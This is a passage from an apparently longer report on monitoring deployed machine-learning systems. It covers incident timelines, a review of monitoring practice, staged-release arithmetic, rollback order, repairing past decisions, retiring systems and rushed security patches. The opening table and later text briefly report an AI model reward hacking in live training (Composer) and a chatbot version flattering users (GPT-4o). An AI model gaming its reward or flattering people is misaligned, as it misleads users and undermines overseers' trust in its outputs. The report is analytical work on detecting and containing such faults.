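| Composer's missing edits, 2026 | Reward hacking in live training | A falling share of answers with edits | Unknown | Unknown | Changed the reward | Unknown |
| Claude Code, 2026 (three changes) | Repetition | Users' complaints | Unknown | 34, 15 and 4 days, including detection | Reversed or fixed each change | Work done in bad sessions |

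The hospital models are missing because researchers simulated their failures, and Google's outages are missing because the published results are totals.

Training had changed the model itself in four of the nine failures: the flattery, the goblins and Composer's two faults. The other five needed little or no learning. One of them, Facebook's bug, took the longest to contain of those with a known containment time.

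Knight, OpenAI and Anthropic had early warnings that they did not act on. Knight received emails naming the faulty function, OpenAI's testers found the new ChatGPT slightly off, and users told Anthropic that Claude Code had got worse. The firms needed someone whose job was to respond, and a decision made in advance about how much evidence was enough to act on. More alarms would probably not have helped. Recognising the warnings that mattered was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the public accounts leave out the vague ones that came to nothing.

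After detection, each firm lost time for a different reason, and a better detector would not have shortened any of the delays. Knight had no way to switch off its router quickly. Facebook's engineers could not find the bug. Zillow had signed contracts for homes it no longer wanted, and OpenAI had already started training its next model.

Published failures are not a representative sample. Most of these became public because of pressure from a regulator, a journalist or angry users, or because the firm had an investigation worth describing. Public reports rarely cover faults that a firm caught within an hour, and can't cover faults that nobody has noticed. An average detection time calculated from the table would therefore not be meaningful. The table can show what went wrong at particular firms, but not how often such failures happen.

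### Monitoring finds faults more easily than causes

Naveed and colleagues published a wider review of monitoring in November 2026. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and got 7,186 results. Two researchers screened these against fixed criteria, which left 60 publications, and following references added another 34. A publication that proposed a monitoring method had to show that practitioners had built or used it, so tests on standard datasets alone did not qualify. Of the final 94 publications, 37 were academic, and most of the other 57 were websites for monitoring tools.

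The review divides monitoring into six stages: deciding what to watch, collecting data, detecting a problem, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and notifying, but people still do most of the setting up of monitors and finding of causes.

Very few publications describe an automatic response. In those that do, the system either blocks unacceptable outputs or retrains the model. Retraining is risky if corrupt data set off the alarm.

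The researchers also counted how many publications reported each problem and how many offered at least a partial solution.

| Problem | Publications reporting it | Publications addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Late or missing outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Badly set alert thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling real drift from noise | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |

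The most common complaint, made in 31 publications, was that it is difficult to trace a fault to one part of a system, and few publications offered help with this. One reason is that most tools monitor only part of the system. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five parts: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the computers that run it, and the business process that uses its outputs. None of the 94 publications covered all five, and only eight covered four. A tool that monitors only the model can detect a change in its answers but not a cause outside the model, such as a supplier running out of yarn.

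Many monitors also fail to measure the kind of drift that usually makes a model wrong, which is a change in how inputs relate to the right answer. Only two publications reported monitoring it, whereas changes in the inputs themselves are among the properties monitored most often. Input changes are easier to measure because they don't require outcomes, which arrive late or never.

These counts show what people write about rather than what firms do, and vendors of monitoring tools have little reason to list problems their tools can't solve. The bias is worst for generative AI, where 46 of 50 publications came from outside academic journals and conferences. But the main finding, that support weakens between detecting a fault and resolving it, fits what happened at Facebook and Anthropic.

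Naveed and colleagues propose testing monitors by deliberately introducing faults, such as corrupt data or a failed server, and checking whether staff can find the source. A firm can do this on a copy of its system to measure its time to detect and time to contain before a real failure occurs.

### How many organisations monitor their models

The best survey covers American hospitals. The American Hospital Association runs it with funding from a US federal health technology office, and *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses its data. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals took part, a response rate of 51%, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally.

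Among the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after putting it into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitor, so readers could get quite different impressions of how common monitoring is, depending on whether they see that figure or the 79%.

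Fewer than 58% of hospitals may monitor their models continuously, because a hospital that checked each model only once after installing it could also answer yes. Another 18% did not know whether anyone monitored their models. The survey usually went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so an alarm at one of these hospitals might not reach anyone with the authority to stop the model.

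The monitoring question covered only predictive AI. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than twice the share in 2024 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, and the 2024 figures don't show who checks those notes.

Evidence from other industries is weaker. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found that 48% of organisations monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Pacific AI sponsored the survey and recruited its 351 respondents through newsletters, business partners and online advertising, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most managers. Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in live use, and some of those that did not monitor may have had no live system to monitor. The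 survey also reports monitoring by small companies as both 9% and 29%, without explaining the difference. Its results support an estimate of about half of organisations, but nothing more precise.

### How large a staged release must be

A staged release protects a firm only if the trial includes enough decisions to reveal a fault. Suppose the old version gets 5% of cases wrong and the firm wants to know whether the new one gets 7% wrong. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). Those choices give the 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula:

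> checked decisions per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

A checked decision is one for which the firm knows the right answer. The time needed to check decisions depends on how many the firm can check each day and how long the right answers take to arrive.

| Decisions checked per version per day | Answers known at once | Answers known after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
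| 10,000 | 5.3 hours | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 2.2 days | 92 days |
| 100 | 22 days | 112 days |

If each version makes 10,000 decisions a day, a firm that checks them all has its answer in under six hours, while a firm that checks 1% needs 22 days. When outcomes take 90 days to appear, checking more decisions hardly helps.

Giving a new version 100 decisions a day and checking them all is far safer than giving it 10,000 a day and checking one in a hundred. Both trials involve 100 checks a day and take 22 days, but if the new version is faulty, the small trial produces 2,200 × 0.02 = 44 extra wrong decisions and the large one produces 220,000 × 0.02 = 4,400.

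The same reasoning helps when outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender could let the new version decide 2,200 applications, then go back to the old version and wait 90 days for the results. The new version would cause about 44 extra errors, compared with 18,000 if it kept making 10,000 decisions a day during the wait. The drawback is that an improved model would go unused for three months.

If the old version keeps nearly all the traffic and the firm checks many of the old version's decisions, the firm knows the old error rate almost exactly and needs to check only about 1,300 decisions from the new version. Detecting smaller differences in error rate takes much larger trials. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,100 decisions per version, and telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 31,000.

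Errors in rare cases are even harder to detect. If the rise from 5% to 7% affects only a group that accounts for one decision in 20, the firm needs 2,200 decisions from that group, which means sampling 44,000 at random. It can avoid most of that work by deliberately sampling more from the group.

All these figures allow a 20% chance of missing the fault and assume that the firm checks the result only once, at the end. If it checks every day and stops as soon as the difference seems significant, it will raise more false alarms than the formula allows for, unless it uses a test designed for repeated checks.

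### What to do first

The cases suggest an order for responding to a fault. It is an inference from a few failures, not a tested procedure.

1. Limit what the system can do. Block its riskiest actions, cap their number or switch it off, without waiting to learn the cause. Knight's engineers looked for the cause first.
2. Freeze learning. Stop training the live model and any later model that uses its outputs, and save the current checkpoint and logs for the investigation. Otherwise, further training may overwrite the restored version.
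3. Restore a known good version. It has to date from before the fault began, which may be several releases back, and it has to work with today's inputs. Knight's old router code failed the second condition, and the ChatGPT version that OpenAI restored may have failed the first.
4. Set aside the contaminated data. Start from the first faulty decision, not from the day someone noticed, and include any test data from the same period. Don't delete these records, because the next step needs them.
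5. Find and repair past decisions.
6. Retrain the model on clean data and release it in stages, or retire it.

Limiting the damage comes before restoring an earlier version because it takes less knowledge. A firm can block purchases within minutes, but it needs some idea of when the fault began to choose the right version to restore. If a good version can be restored with one command, doing so immediately may be the quickest way to limit the damage. Repairing the records comes before retraining because the next model will learn from them.

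Switching a system off can be unsafe, as with Facebook's downranking. A hospital that turns off an alarm for unstable patients needs nurses to check those patients more often. Firms therefore have to decide beforehand what will replace each system, and practise the change.

Naveed and colleagues recommend that new automatic responses begin as suggestions to staff, then run with a person's approval, and become fully automatic only after they prove correct. This is sensible for retraining but too slow for trading limits, because trading errors can ruin a firm in a few minutes. An unnecessary automatic stop usually loses the firm some business, and staff can reverse the stop.

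TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* advises firms to make one person responsible for raising the alarm and to set rules in advance, such as pausing a release if staff override 30% of the system's outputs. No evidence supports the 30% figure, but any threshold agreed in advance would have helped Anthropic decide when complaints about Claude Code had exceeded normal variation.

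### Finding and repairing past decisions

Restoring a good model does not help people the faulty one has already turned down, overcharged or misinformed. To find them, the firm needs a log of each decision, its inputs and the model version that made it. The firm can then run the same inputs through the restored model and look for different answers.

The faulty version of the million-decision system from the first section made 4 million decisions in four days and got 7% wrong, or 280,000. The old version would have got 5% wrong, or 200,000. This example assumes that every decision is yes or no and that the two versions disagree on 120,000 of them.

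| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version right | 3,700,000 | 20,000 |
| Faulty version wrong | 100,000 | 180,000 |

By reviewing the 120,000 disagreements, the staff would find 100,000 wrong decisions without reading the other 3.88 million. They should not restore all the old version's answers, because that would turn 20,000 correct decisions into wrong ones. The rerun also won't reveal the 180,000 cases that both versions get wrong. The update didn't cause those errors, but the people affected may not care which version made them.

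If the staff can review only 5,000 cases a day, all 120,000 will take 24 days, so they have to choose where to start. Decisions that have not yet taken effect should come first, since the firm can still cancel them. At Zillow, these would have been the home purchases it had agreed to but not yet completed, although it was already bound by contract. Decisions that could do serious or growing harm, such as wrong medical advice or a frozen bank account, should come next.

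Some mistakes are easy to reverse. A lender can reopen an application, and a bank can unblock a card. But if a family lost a house because the lender refused a mortgage, reopening the application does not get the house back, so the lender may owe compensation as well. The firm also has to correct any copies of the decision it sent to others, such as a credit bureau, because another company's model may learn from them.

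Anthropic compensated people by resetting all Claude Code subscribers' usage limits, without working out whom each fault had affected. This is reasonable when the harm to each person is small and the records are hard to untangle, but it would be a poor remedy for a few people with large losses.

Even a perfect log of a chatbot's replies may not show what users did after reading them. OpenAI could identify which replies came from the flattering version, but not who had acted on them. A firm can tell the users who received such replies that some advice was unreliable and point out the most dangerous kinds. Searching private conversations to find those users intrudes on their privacy, even if the firm reads their medical questions only to warn them. Automated searches with strict limits on what staff can see would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

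### When to retire a system

Most faulty systems deserve a repair. Retirement is the better choice when one of these conditions holds:

- The fault keeps coming back, or it comes from whatever makes the system popular, as with GPT-4o's flattery.
- The firm can't learn of errors soon enough to keep the losses bearable. This was Zillow's position, unless it had accepted a much smaller business.
- No clean version or clean training data remain.
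- Nobody is responsible for the system, or nobody has tested it since the software around it changed. Power Peg met this condition for years.
- A simpler rule or a person does the job nearly as well with less risk.

A firm can use arithmetic to help judge whether it can bear the losses. Suppose a model saves a firm $50,000 a month but develops a serious fault every two years on average, and each fault costs $1.2 million because the firm takes four weeks to find and stop it. The faults cost an average of $50,000 a month, which cancels the saving. If better monitoring cut the four weeks to two, the faults would cost about $25,000 a month, and the model would be worth keeping if the monitoring cost less than the remaining $25,000 a month. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, which a firm should count even when it does not have to pay for it.

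Retirement is complete only when nothing can start the system again and nothing still learns from it:

1. Tell the people who depend on the system, give them a date and offer a replacement. If the system is dangerous, switch it off first and explain afterwards.
2. Find everything that can call it, including settings, flags, test tools and other companies' software. Tay came back through a test, and developers could still use GPT-4o after OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT.
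3. Delete the code and the model from every live server, and have a second person confirm it. Keep one archived copy, which the live system can't reach, for investigators and courts.
4. Withdraw its reward signals and outputs from training data, and check the models already in training. GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit even without the Nerdy personality.
5. Settle what the system has left behind, such as contracts, open orders and wrong decisions awaiting repair.
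6. Set an alarm for any attempt to use it.

The last step takes little effort and is unusually reliable. A retired system should receive no requests, so even one is a reason to investigate. Under this rule, the first of Knight's 97 emails about Power Peg would have been enough reason to investigate.

The firm must also retire the old system's monitors. Naveed and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a monitor that looks obsolete may be the only one covering something still in use.

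### What caution costs

These precautions slow improvement. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the firm tries each new version on 1% of them for 22 days. If a new version lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point, the trial leads to about 2,200 avoidable errors, because the old version still makes the other 9,900 decisions each day. If it raises the error rate by 2 points, the trial prevents about 4,400 errors, assuming a full release would have run for 22 days before anyone noticed.

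With these numbers, trials prevent more errors than they cause only if more than a third of updates are bad. Few firms have that many bad updates, so counting errors without weighing their severity would often favour releasing faster. The argument for a trial is strongest when one bad update can do irreversible damage, as at Knight. For a music recommender, a few hours of testing may be enough. Checking more decisions shortens the trial, which reduces the harm from delay while keeping the protection.

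False alarms waste time and lead people to distrust and ignore alarms. With a 5% significance level, a version that is no worse than the old one has a 2.5% chance of looking worse. A firm that tried to release 600 such versions in four months, as Cursor could, would wrongly hold back about 15. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often choose thresholds by personal judgement, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes. A colleague who gets that alert a year later may not know whether a 10% change matters.

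Adding monitors can make a firm slower to respond. The firm would do better to have a few alarms that each lead to a specific action, and to review regularly which alarms staff have ignored.

### When the update is itself urgent

Delaying an update to test it is hardest to justify when the current version is dangerous. Banks and government agencies faced this problem with security patches in November 2026. AI tools had been finding software flaws much faster than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). The head of technology at another security company told the newspaper that emergency patches go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

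Several large organisations had outages within a few days of each other:

- On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flight departures across the country for about four and a half hours, after excess data had flooded its communications network.
- On 16 November a software bug slowed some transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had a separate failure, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*.
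- On 17 November news broke that an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, had been running badly.

Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched security patches to outages at the NSA and banks, but the evidence is thin. Warner called his assessment preliminary, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, and the head of the regulator that supervises JPMorgan called its outage an isolated incident. The FAA was investigating two sites, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. Rushed patches at the banks remain possible, but the public record does not show that they caused all the outages or that the outages had a common cause.

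The FAA's response followed much of the order suggested above. The network stabilized once engineers isolated the two sites. The agency then stopped installing that type of router and disabled the relevant function on others while the search for the root cause continued.

Even if patches caused some of the outages, delaying them is also risky, because attackers can exploit a flaw while the firm tests the repair. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He told Forlini that firms don't always have time to test every update fully.

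Not all patches need to be installed equally fast, though. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, or 1.4%. A bank could rush the patches for those flaws and for systems open to the internet, and test the rest in stages. Some risk would remain, since nobody knows which flaw attackers will use next and some attacks go unnoticed. But rushing every patch is risky too. If a bank installs 1,000 patches in a week and one in 200 breaks something, it has five faults at once, and its engineers will have as much trouble separating them as Anthropic had with three. If the bank can switch off the vulnerable function for a day, it can use that time to test the patch without leaving the flaw open.

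A firm can also give an urgent model update a short trial. If each version makes 10,000 decisions a day and the firm can check them at once, it will have checked about 420 from each after an hour. That is roughly enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, though not from one of 7%. The firm could then release the update, keep the old version ready, and send the old version a small random share of decisions for the rest of the day to look for smaller faults in the update. If the old version is too dangerous even for that, the firm can run it without acting on its answers and compare them with the new version's.
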